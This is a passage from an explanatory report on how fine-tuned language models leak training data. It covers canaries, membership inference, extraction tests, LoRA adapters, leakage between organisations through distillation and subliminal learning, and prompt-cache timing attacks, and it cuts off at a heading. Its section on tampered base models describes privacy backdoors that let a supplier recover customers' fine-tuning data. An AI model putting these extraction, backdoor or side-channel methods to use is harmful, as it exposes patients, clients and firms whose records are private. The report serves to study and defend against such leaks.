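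A test for exact matches misses copies with a changed word or comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The model had a 14% chance of continuing one line of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 36% chance of continuing it either exactly or with slight changes. Its most likely answer was one of the slightly changed versions, so a test that checked only that answer for an exact match would have missed the copying. In the same paper, allowing small changes raised the share of Wikipedia passages that Ai2's OLMo 2 32B could be made to reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

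### Planting a secret

It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised a sentence or simply predicted it well. Random strings avoid this problem, because general knowledge doesn't help a model to guess them. Before training, the tester adds a made-up string to the data, such as "the archive door code is 4827". This is a canary. After training, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to each of the 10,000 possible codes and ranks them. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues defined the canary's exposure as

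exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible strings and the likeliest string has rank 1. If 4827 comes first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1) = 13.3 bits, the maximum, and the model's best guess is the right code. If it comes 100th, the exposure is 6.6 bits, and someone who tried the codes in the model's order would need 100 attempts. A model that had learned nothing about the code would rank it around 5,000th on average, which gives an exposure of 1 bit.

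A canary only measures how well the model memorises strings of the same kind, repeated the same number of times. A careful tester would therefore plant several kinds and vary the number of copies. The organisation has to plan this before training, because it can't add canaries to a finished model.

### Detecting that a document was in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. It can do harm even if nobody recovers any text. If a clinic trained a model only on the notes of patients with HIV, proof that someone's note was in the data would reveal that person's diagnosis.

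The test scores each document, usually by how well the model predicts it compared with another model that never saw it. The tester then picks a cut-off. AUC summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, but someone who wants to claim with confidence that a document was in the training data needs to know how many training documents the test catches (true positives) when it wrongly flags very few others (false positives).

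Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 short texts from Wikipedia. Their test correctly identified 66.3% of these as training data at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at a rate of 0.1%. If an attacker had 100,000 candidate documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, the test would flag 663 documents correctly and 990 wrongly at the 1% rate. At the 0.1% rate, it would flag 140 correctly and 99 wrongly.

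The best earlier method caught only 17.5% at the looser setting, on the same model and data. An organisation relying on that method would have badly underestimated the risk, and relying on today's best method could lead to the same error.

### What the tests miss

Membership inference can identify a document as training data even when extraction is unlikely to recover its text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes some models for which membership inference scored 0.97 out of 1 but extraction recovered nothing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the 1,000 texts its test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

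Extraction tests can also overstate memorisation. A model asked for 2¹⁰⁰ may give the right answer because it can do arithmetic, even if the same question was in its training data. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their data and found that models with a large enough training set reproduced texts from it no more often than texts outside it. A good extraction test therefore includes a comparison with a model that was not trained on the data.

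Paraphrased copying is harder to measure than verbatim copying. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers and ran its output through plagiarism-detection software. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training data, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50%. A test for exact matches would have missed these cases, even though a reader would have learned much of what a paper said from them.

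None of these tests detects what a model reveals through general patterns. Suppose an insurer trains a model on thousands of settlement letters, and an opposing lawyer gets the model to draft an offer. The draft might match no letter in the archive, yet its figure could show roughly how much the insurer usually pays. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this kind of leakage follows from the purpose of fine-tuning, which is to make a model absorb the character of its training data. Internal policies and strategic plans can leak in the same way. An organisation can look for such leaks by asking the model the questions a competitor would ask, but there is no standard way to score the answers.

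### Why small archives are at particular risk

Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, to measure how much a model can store. The models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter, and adding more data didn't raise that limit. The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models trained on random labels.

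At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the forty-person law firm's archive of 235 million tokens contains at most 4 billion bits and would fit even at the lower estimate of capacity. A model of the same size would have only about 0.3 bits for each of the 80 billion tokens in NYU Langone's notes, far too little to store them all. These figures are for total capacity, some of which a base model has already used for public knowledge. Even so, a typical fine-tuned model is large enough to memorise a small firm's files.

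Membership inference also becomes easier as the archive shrinks. Morris and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different numbers of short texts. Their test, on which guessing scores 50, scored 54.6 with 171 million texts and 95.9 with 19 million.

Developers with a small archive also have reason to train on it in several passes, which can make membership inference more accurate. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another of the same design for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC for membership inference was 0.62 after one pass and 0.74 after two. For a larger model, it rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth. DatologyAI's method for getting better models from specialist text uses even more passes.

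Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were consistently more vulnerable when the amount of training data was fixed. The trend disappeared when they increased the data along with the model. Most firms are in the first situation, because they can easily download a larger base model but have a limited number of their own documents to train it on.

Repetition inside the archive has a similar effect. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted random eight-digit numbers in an adapter's training data and measured how many of each number's 26.4 bits it stored after three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 of one that appeared four times and 23.8 of one that appeared sixteen times. Removing duplicate documents doesn't reduce the repetition of a client's account number that appears in 400 different letters.

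The last factor in memorisation is how unusual the text is. Morris and colleagues found that, in a model trained mostly on English text, the texts with the rarest words were generally the most memorised. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. In a company's data, the equivalents are project codenames, patient numbers and foreign surnames, which are often the parts the company most wants to protect.

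An internal archive can easily combine all of these. It is small compared with the model, training needs several passes over it, and it repeats the same details across documents and contains many strings found nowhere else. Training on it usually comes last, after the public text, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training tend to be easier to detect.

### FlexOlmo's extraction test

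FlexOlmo's developers, Shi and colleagues, tested how much text someone could recover from an expert that a data owner had shared. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had it write ten 256-token continuations for each document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

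| Model | Share of documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included | 0.7% |
| Mathematics expert as an ordinary model on its own | 1.6% |
| Model deliberately overfitted, with 100 passes over a small dataset | 60% |

The 60% result confirms that the test can detect heavy memorisation. The 0.1% seems to come from documents whose openings largely determine what follows. Subtracting that 0.1% leaves about 150 documents in 10,000 that the expert on its own probably reproduced because it had trained on them.

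Joining the expert to the other parts more than halved the rate. This is somewhat reassuring for an owner whose partners can only query the joined model. But a partner who holds the parameters could run the expert without most of the other parts, so it is safer to plan for the higher rate.

Shi and colleagues chose the mathematics expert because its dataset was the smallest and it was the only expert they describe as having made three passes over its data. They therefore regard the rates as a likely upper bound. That is reasonable for their own seven datasets, but a company that trains on a much smaller archive with more passes could see higher rates. Their test also used short prefixes of 32 tokens. When Cooper and colleagues tested Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* on Llama 3.1 70B, they could extract about 12.5% of it with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Someone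 who already has the first two pages of a confidential report may be able to recover much more than Shi and colleagues' test suggests.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Adapters leak less than full fine-tuning in most tests. Ilić and colleagues trained three models in both ways on 10,000 short texts from news articles, and measured how many of the texts their membership test caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

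| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The adapter's advantage shrinks as the base model grows, and most firms would use a model at least as large as the biggest one here. The advantage also depends on the training data. The test caught 46.7% with a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 trained on a different set of news texts.

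Wang and Li used plagiarism software to check the output of models with LoRA adapters and found almost no copying, even when each document appeared 20 times in the training data. They suggest that LoRA could help to preserve privacy. But when Tan and colleagues planted numbers in the training data, their adapter stored most of the bits of any number that appeared at least four times.

Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and Li let the models write freely and looked for copied passages, whereas Tan and colleagues measured the answer to the exact question about each secret. Wang and Li also attached adapters only to the attention parts. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward networks store about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size, and more than four times as much in one model. Engineers often adapt the feed-forward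 networks because it improves accuracy, so a firm can't assume its adapter will behave like Wang and Li's.

A larger adapter can also memorise more of its training data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with the adapter's rank and then levels off. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter, which adds about 40 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, can store at least 10 megabytes of random data. That is enough for about three million eight-digit customer numbers.

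Reinforcement learning may be safer than training on examples. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter design both ways on simple arithmetic, to similar accuracy. Training on examples stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training questions, compared with about 57 for reinforcement learning. In a separate task with planted secrets, reinforcement learning stored none of them, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so earned no reward for it. These were synthetic tasks on a model with 500 million parameters. Real systems usually combine both kinds of training, as the Beijing heating company's did.

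### Whether a low average is good enough

Shi and colleagues consider FlexOlmo viable as it stands for owners who are "comfortable with this minimal leakage" and whose data isn't private or sensitive. This seems right for some owners, such as publishers. A publisher's archive is valuable mainly in bulk, so a competitor who managed to obtain the first lines of every article and recovered 1.6% of the archive would gain very little.

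At the same rate, a hospital's 7.25 million notes would yield 116,000, each about a real patient. The real number could be far lower or higher, since nobody has run this test on those notes, but leaking even a small fraction of those 116,000 would be a serious breach.

A model that memorises little of its training data on average can also memorise some texts almost completely. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the large book collection in its training data, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For 43% of the Harry Potter text, a single extraction attempt with the right prefix would succeed at least half the time. The researchers also got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from only its first few words. They could extract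 under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

Famous books are an unusual case because quotations and copies of them appear all over the web. Few internal documents have that many copies, and the most repeated text, such as standard contract clauses, is often the least secret. But some internal documents are probably still easier to recover than others, and these can include sensitive ones. The thick file of a patient with a rare disease, for example, has both the unusual words and the repetition that make text easier to recover.

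The average is therefore a poor basis for approving a model trained on personal or client records, because leaking one diagnosis or one source's name can do harm even if 98% of the archive can't be recovered. An organisation should also test the records whose exposure would do the most damage, one at a time and with long prefixes.

### Who can run the tests

The organisation is best placed to test its own model because it has the training documents. To calculate exact extraction probabilities, it also needs the probability that the model gives to each token. Ilić and colleagues' membership test needs the base model or a similar public one as well. A firm that runs a tuned open-weight model on its own machines has all of this. A firm that buys a tuned model as a service may receive only text. In that case it can count how often a secret appears in repeated answers, but it can't calculate small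 probabilities and would have to ask the provider for access or test results.

If only staff can use the model, fewer people can attack it, but outside researchers, patients and clients can't test the organisation's claim that the model leaks little unless the organisation lets them. A hospital could deal with this by hiring an outside tester and giving them supervised access to the model and a sample of the notes.

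Staff are also the people most likely to find leaks. They know how the firm's letters begin, what its projects are called and which clients it has, so they can write better prompts than outsiders. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a tuned model can also leak by accident during ordinary work. Output filters can catch a credit card number by its format, but they can't detect whether a paragraph about pay comes from a file the employee isn't allowed to read.

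### After a theft of the parameters

A thief who copies the parameters can run every test the owner's testers can, but can't check the results against the original documents. The thief can read exact token probabilities instead of estimating them by sending a prompt thousands of times. If the organisation started from a public base model, the thief can also download that model and compare the two. The differences come largely from the private training, so they help to show which names, numbers and documents the model saw.

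If someone steals a copy of the model, output filters on the owner's server don't apply to that copy, and deleting or retraining the original doesn't affect it. The thief can also wait for better methods of finding out what the model was trained on. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Ilić and colleagues' test identified 14.0% of the training texts in fine-tuned GPT-2, while the best earlier method identified 1.8%. A model that seems safe by today's tests may seem much less safe in a few years, when many of the diagnoses and trade secrets in it will still be sensitive.

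A stolen model is less damaging than a stolen archive, since the thief gets only what the parameters stored and often can't tell a true record from a plausible invention. But the organisation can't know exactly what the model stored, so it should respond as if the thief had some of the documents. It can replace any passwords and access codes that were in the training data. If it has kept the training documents and its own copy of the model, it can also score records by how easy they are to extract and first warn the people whose records score highest. A low score would not prove that a record is safe, because the thief may have a better test.

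## Whether leakage between organisations' models can be ruled out

It is possible to prove that a model will not leak another organisation's data, although no test can prove that it keeps its own training data safe. If a hospital's notes played no part in making a bank's model, no method can extract them from that model. Establishing that the notes played no part is difficult.

### The argument from independence

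Write organisation A's model as

M_A = T(D_A, P, R)

where T is the training procedure, D_A is A's private data, P is all the public material, including any base model, and R stands for the random numbers used in training, such as those that set the order of the documents. Organisation B has private data D_B. Suppose that D_B enters neither D_A nor P, that the engineers chose T without using it, and that R is independent of all the data.

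Now fix A's data and the public material at particular values a and p. The model is then T(a, p, R), in which only R can still vary. Since R is independent of D_B, for any possible model m and any possible contents b of B's files

Pr(M_A = m | D_A = a, P = p, D_B = b) = Pr(T(a, p, R) = m) = Pr(M_A = m | D_A = a, P = p)

By Bayes' rule, the same is true in the other direction:

Pr(D_B = b | M_A = m, D_A = a, P = p) = Pr(D_B = b | D_A = a, P = p)

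So someone who already has A's data and the public material learns nothing more about B's files from A's model, even with a copy of every parameter. Queries can't reveal more than the parameters do, because each answer depends only on the parameters, the question and fresh random numbers. The result holds for any number of queries and for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A's model can still reveal something about B. Two hospitals in the same city treat the same flu epidemic, so one hospital's model may show that the other was probably busy in January, but the first hospital's own records already showed that. The proof also doesn't cover how much effort it takes to find information, so if B's documents are on an obscure public web page, A's model might make them easier to find.

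*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term noninterference for a more general form of this property. According to SRI, where the theory was developed, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Here, B could replace its whole archive with random text without changing the probability of any possible version of A's model. Noninterference is a stricter standard than the proof meets, because it covers everything that A can observe in a running system, including how quickly answers arrive, while the proof covers only the model.

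### When A's files contain B's documents

The most ordinary way for the argument to fail is that some of B's data is already in A's files. A carmaker may send confidential drawings to a parts supplier, two rivals may hire the same law firm, or an engineer may change jobs and bring files along. If the supplier trains a model on its whole email archive, the training data includes the carmaker's drawings. The equations still hold, but they do not protect the carmaker, because they show only that the model reveals no more than the supplier's files do.

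Email makes leakage more likely because it duplicates text. A supplier's staff may forward one price list to twenty colleagues, and repetition in training data is one of the main causes of memorisation.

A can leave out messages from outside addresses, folders that belong to joint projects and documents with another firm's confidentiality notice. A and B could also compare digital fingerprints of their files, which would reveal exact copies without either firm showing the other its text. Neither method catches a manager's notes of a meeting at which B explained its plans. Filtering can't solve the problem for some organisations, because most of their data is other people's secrets. A consultancy that trains one model on all its clients' files has built a pooled model, even if only the consultancy uses it. The independence argument would apply to its clients only if each had a separate partition.

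### When the base model has seen B's data

The argument also assumes that P is public. This is false if the base model's developer has updated it with customers' files, conversations or records of which answers they liked. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they don't train on business customers' data without permission, but B's employees may not always use the business service. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the public chat versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral as typically keeping what users type, partly to improve the models. If an analyst pastes a draft contract into a personal account, the contract could therefore end up in a later base model, and then in the models of all the firms that build on it.

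Such text can be hard to detect in the base model but become recoverable after fine-tuning. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's names and email addresses from the archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They then trained the models further on Wikipedia text until direct questions recovered fewer addresses. They had each model guess addresses, kept the guesses it rated most likely and fine-tuned it on those. Across six models, this raised the share of target addresses recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the researchers supplied no correct answers for the fine-tuning.

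One comparison by Li and colleagues directly supports the independence argument. They attached the same trained adapters to two versions of a model. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the version that had once seen the addresses, but didn't rise at all in a matching version that had never seen them. They also found that the method worked much less well when names and secrets had no guessable connection, so a random password would probably be harder to recover than an address built from somebody's name.

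B can rule out this route for documents it wrote after the base model was published. A base model published in March can't have learned from a report that B wrote that June, so the report can't reach A's model through the base as long as A keeps building on that exact version. For older documents, B has to rely on what the developer says about its training data.

### Training text that another model wrote

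Firms increasingly train their models on text written by another model. About a third of Thomson's training mixture, for example, consisted of rephrased versions of the company's own documents. If the writing model was trained on organisation B's files, B's data enters organisation A's training through it, even if A supplies all the original documents. This could happen if a provider tuned one writing model on many customers' files and then used it for each of them.

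Researchers have studied leakage between models mostly through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's text or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that distillation alone gave only limited privacy to the teacher's training data, and that attacks worked best when the teacher's and student's data were similar, as two banks' files would be.

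In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) split 11,000 examples of instructions and answers into halves. They trained teacher language models on one half and used only the other half to train the students. Across six distillation methods, membership inference against the students reached AUCs of 0.64 to 0.83 for the teachers' half. Membership inference was much weaker at identifying individual records. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the tests on GPT-2 students caught an average of only 6.8% of the teacher's examples, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. This average includes some weak tests, so a determined attacker would do better.

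Student models seem to inherit little word-for-word text from their teachers. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found 1,955 passages that a 12-billion-parameter teacher had memorised but an ordinary small model had not. A student of the same small size, trained on the teacher's probabilities, reproduced 18 of them. This is reassuring, particularly because the student had trained on the same passages and so had more opportunity to memorise them than A's model would have. But students trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many such passages, and a firm would normally get text rather than probabilities from a writing model.

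Text generated by a teacher model can reveal what was in its training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews or news articles and used it to generate new ones. From the new text alone, they could tell which planted records had been in the training data, with an AUC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news.

Even text that the student writes itself can carry information from the teacher. In one recent method, the student answers a question, and the teacher scores each token using a confidential reference answer that the student never sees. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained 15 students this way on mathematics, medicine and programming. They could still tell which records had been used in training, with an average AUC of 0.875. Their attacker knew the full record and could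 train comparison models on similar data, so the result shows what a well-prepared insider could do.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that A couldn't restore independence by deleting every passage that mentions B. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a strong preference for cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student sometimes favoured cats too.

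Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Let δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the starting model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ. A student that begins at the same starting point and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJδ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

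δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves somewhat towards it, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting model, because its J is different. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that had started from different random numbers.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 10,000 lists of numbers and Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. With a LoRA adapter of rank 32, the share of answers that named the wolf as a favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect was weaker with smaller and larger adapters, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and mostly vanished when the model's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training.

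Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on two points. They found the effect with full fine-tuning, and also between models that shared neither their starting numbers nor their training data. They counted a run as a success if the student liked the animal more than every student in a comparison group that had trained on an ordinary model's numbers:

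| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model therefore makes the effect much stronger in these tests but isn't necessary. In a second set of experiments, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training that had also damaged their general language ability.

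A preference for wolves is very different from a customer list, and none of these experiments passed a confidential document through lists of numbers. But they do show that a search that finds no mention of B in A's training text doesn't prove the text is safe. The conditions that favour transfer are also common in business, because a provider's customers often build on the same base model, usually with LoRA.

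### Settings, filters and reward models

B's data can also affect A's model through the training procedure T. Suppose a provider tries eight learning rates on B's documents and uses the best one for all its customers. A's model then depends on B's data only through a choice among eight options. A choice among k options can carry at most log₂ k bits, so A's model can reveal at most 3 bits about B's files in this way. Even publishing the chosen learning rate would reveal almost nothing about B's files.

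No such small limit applies to a filter or a reward model (which scores answers during reinforcement learning), because both may have billions of parameters. If a provider trains a reward model on corrections from many insurers' claims handlers, each insurer's model learns from the others' habits. Even a simple filter can reveal something. If a provider removes from A's data every passage that also appears in B's, someone at A who notices the gaps can work out which passages B also has.

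Selecting from existing examples can be enough to pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers gave a model a biasing instruction and kept the pairs where this most raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They did not edit the answers. Models trained on the selected pairs picked up the bias, even when they were different from the model used for the selection. A filter tuned on several customers' data could unintentionally have a similar effect.

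### Base models that somebody has tampered with

The independence argument covers leaks of B's data through A's model, but not leaks of A's data to the supplier of its base model. A dishonest supplier can alter a model before release so that it later retains more of a customer's training data than it normally would. Two papers, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, demonstrated this. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made membership inference more accurate, and Feng and Tramèr (2024) reconstructed individual training examples.

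In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tampered with an open-source model before it was fine-tuned, and afterwards needed only to send it questions. In realistic conditions, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 questions in a fine-tuning set word for word. The tampering was hard to notice, and an altered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored exactly the same on MMLU as the original. Longer fine-tuning and differential privacy did not stop the attack without making the model much less useful.

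The attack relies on training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Training only on the answers should therefore help, but a firm doing continued pre-training on plain documents can't do this, because the model learns to predict all of the text. A better protection is to keep outsiders from querying the model at all, so that the base model's publisher can't collect anything. Choosing a base model from a publisher with a lot to lose also helps, though the firm still has to trust the publisher without proof.

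### Leaks from shared machines

Fully independent models can still leak information if they run on shared machines. The best-measured example is the prompt cache. When two requests begin with the same text, a server can save its calculations for that text and reuse them, which makes the second answer faster. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast answer that somebody else recently sent the same text.

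Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for prompt caches shared between customers. They used one account to send prompts of 5,000 random letters and another to send prompts with the same first 95%, then compared the second account's response times with those for fresh prompts. They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI for one of its embedding models, shared a cache between customers. After the researchers warned the providers, at least five made changes.

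An attacker must already have a good guess at the text, but can use the cache to confirm it. For example, a rival might check whether somebody has just sent a standard merger agreement with a certain company's name at the top. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists three published attacks that go further and reconstruct whole prompts.

Even if a server hides how quickly it answers a cached request, an attacker can still find out whether a text is cached by timing unrelated requests of their own. Sun and Xiao (2026) explain in *Where the Savings Go* that servers usually process requests in a queue, so when one request skips some work, everything behind it finishes sooner. In their tests, with realistic traffic at up to half of one server's capacity and texts of 256 tokens or more, an attacker making a single attempt answered "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was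 cached than when it wasn't. Random delays helped only when they were about ten times as long as the time saved.

They also proved that this conflict is unavoidable. A customer can observe any speed it gains from other customers' cached text, and that gain reveals something about the text. If the sharing reveals nothing to customers, only the provider can benefit from it. The practical answer is to give each customer a separate cache, which *Mirage* (2026) describes as the most direct defence, but this loses the savings from sharing. Commercial services now generally limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. But Sun and Xiao report that some resellers merge their clients' identities, so firms that buy through the same reseller may still share a cache without knowing it.

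Prompt caches are mainly a risk to organisations that share a model. Saved calculations from one model are useless to a model with different parameters, so a firm with its own model faces little risk from other firms' requests. When firms use retrieval with a shared model, their prompts contain passages from internal documents, which the cache could expose. Firms with separate models on the same machines may still be able to infer from delays how busy the others are.

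A failure of the cloud system itself can expose much more. According to tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure*, researchers at the security firm Wiz showed in April 2024 that they could reach other customers' private models and data sets on a major AI hosting platform. They exploited configuration mistakes together with a model file format that can run code when a server opens it.

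Smaller mistakes can have the same result. In many document indexes, each search has to specify the customer it is for, and a programmer who forgets this can expose every customer's documents. Some preview versions of Azure AI Search had a similar fault, returning protected files when no user was named.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried 55 attacks on a system in which each department had its own model instance, document store and access rules. The system stopped 92% of them, and the remaining risks came from wrongly configured credentials and shared logging. The researchers designed both the system and the tests, and ran it on a private installation, so the result is weak evidence about commercial clouds. But the weak points are plausible, because engineers often separate the models carefully but send all their logs to one place.

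### Why a test can't show that there is no leak

The obvious test of separation is to plant canaries, such as made-up door codes, in B's data and check whether A's model ranks them well above chance. If it does, something has leaked, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that nothing has.

A clean canary test cannot rule out leakage, partly for statistical reasons. If each canary had a 1% chance of leaking, the probability that none of 300 independent canaries leaked would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result with 300 canaries is therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% of such strings leak. In an archive of a million records, that still allows thousands of leaks, and real records may leak more easily than the canaries.

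Testers may also be using the wrong kind of canary. They usually choose strange strings because models memorise them well. But Meeus and colleagues found that a model asked to write ordinary text rarely repeats such strings, which makes these canaries poor at detecting leaks through model-written training data. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the written text as from the model itself. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending worked better.

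A test may be too weak to detect leakage. Lu and colleagues examined student models on which the best existing method for each model had an average AUC of only 0.614, so an auditor might have concluded that there was little to find. Gu and colleagues found no sign of caching at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts.

More samples and better canaries would not remove the basic difficulty, which is that an auditor can't tell from an answer alone whether it leaks B's data. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that security properties such as the absence of leakage are more than a list of forbidden behaviours. If B's door code is 4827 and A's model gives that number when asked about a door, the answer is harmless provided the model would have been just as likely to give it had B's code been 9153. Whether that is so depends on how A's model was made.

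### What an auditor would need

An auditor therefore has to examine the inputs and the machines, and use canaries only to look for mistakes:

| Evidence | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage: the source of every training document | That no other customer's upload went in | Whether A's own emails and notes repeat B's secrets |
| A frozen base model with a known hash | That nobody has changed the base since its publication | What the publisher trained it on, and whether the publisher tampered with it |
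| The same records for models that write, filter or score training data | That these did not learn from other customers | What went into their own base models |
| A list of settings and the data used to choose them | That shared choices carry only a few bits | Informal choices that nobody wrote down |
| Separate training jobs, storage and credentials | That one customer's job can't read another's files | Unknown faults in the cloud system |
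| Separate caches, logs and document indexes | That requests and documents don't mix after training | Small timing effects on shared machines |

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing even one of the model's parameters changes the hash, so the auditor can compare hashes to check in minutes whether the provider's copy of the base model matches the published one.

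An even stronger check on the training job is for the auditor to repeat it on a separate machine that holds only the recorded inputs, including the random numbers. If the result is identical to A's model, down to the last digit, the recorded inputs were enough to produce it, and B's data can have had no influence except through them. Exact repetition takes planning, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The provider has to use repeatable settings from the start, which may slow down training. The extra cost would be modest for a small adapter, but for a model like Lang1 it could mean paying for the $180,000 run twice.

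A firm that downloads a base model, checks its hash and trains on its own machines already has most of this evidence. A customer of a training service has to get it from the provider, and can ask before signing for the base model's hash, a list of every other model used in preparing the data, and the right to have an outside auditor inspect the job records. If the provider can't name the models that wrote or filtered the training text, it has no way to show that its customers' models are independent, however well it separates their files.

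## Leakage between departments and clearance levels inside one organisation

An organisation can prove that no competitor's data reached its model and still leak its own secrets internally. A bank keeps its merger team's files from its traders, and a company keeps salary records from most of its staff. An organisation removes these barriers if it trains one model on all its documents and gives everyone access to it.

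### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that, until then, models in classified settings could read secret documents but could not be trained on them. Under the plan, a company would train a copy of its model in a data centre approved for classified work. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. A model trained on "only internal data" would thus be a commercial model, already trained on public text, that was trained further on secret files.

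According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw little danger of classified information reaching the public, since only the military would use these models. He was more concerned that if the whole department used the same model, staff could get information from it that they weren't cleared to see.

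The department has since quickly expanded its use of AI. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies to deploy their systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). These steps let models read classified documents, but don't show whether any company has started training models on those documents.

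The department offers ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for sensitive unclassified work on one platform, GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the platform is intended for more than 3 million people. Fortune (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use it for training. Not training on the data avoids Mehta's problem, at least for the model's parameters.

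### Microsoft's rule
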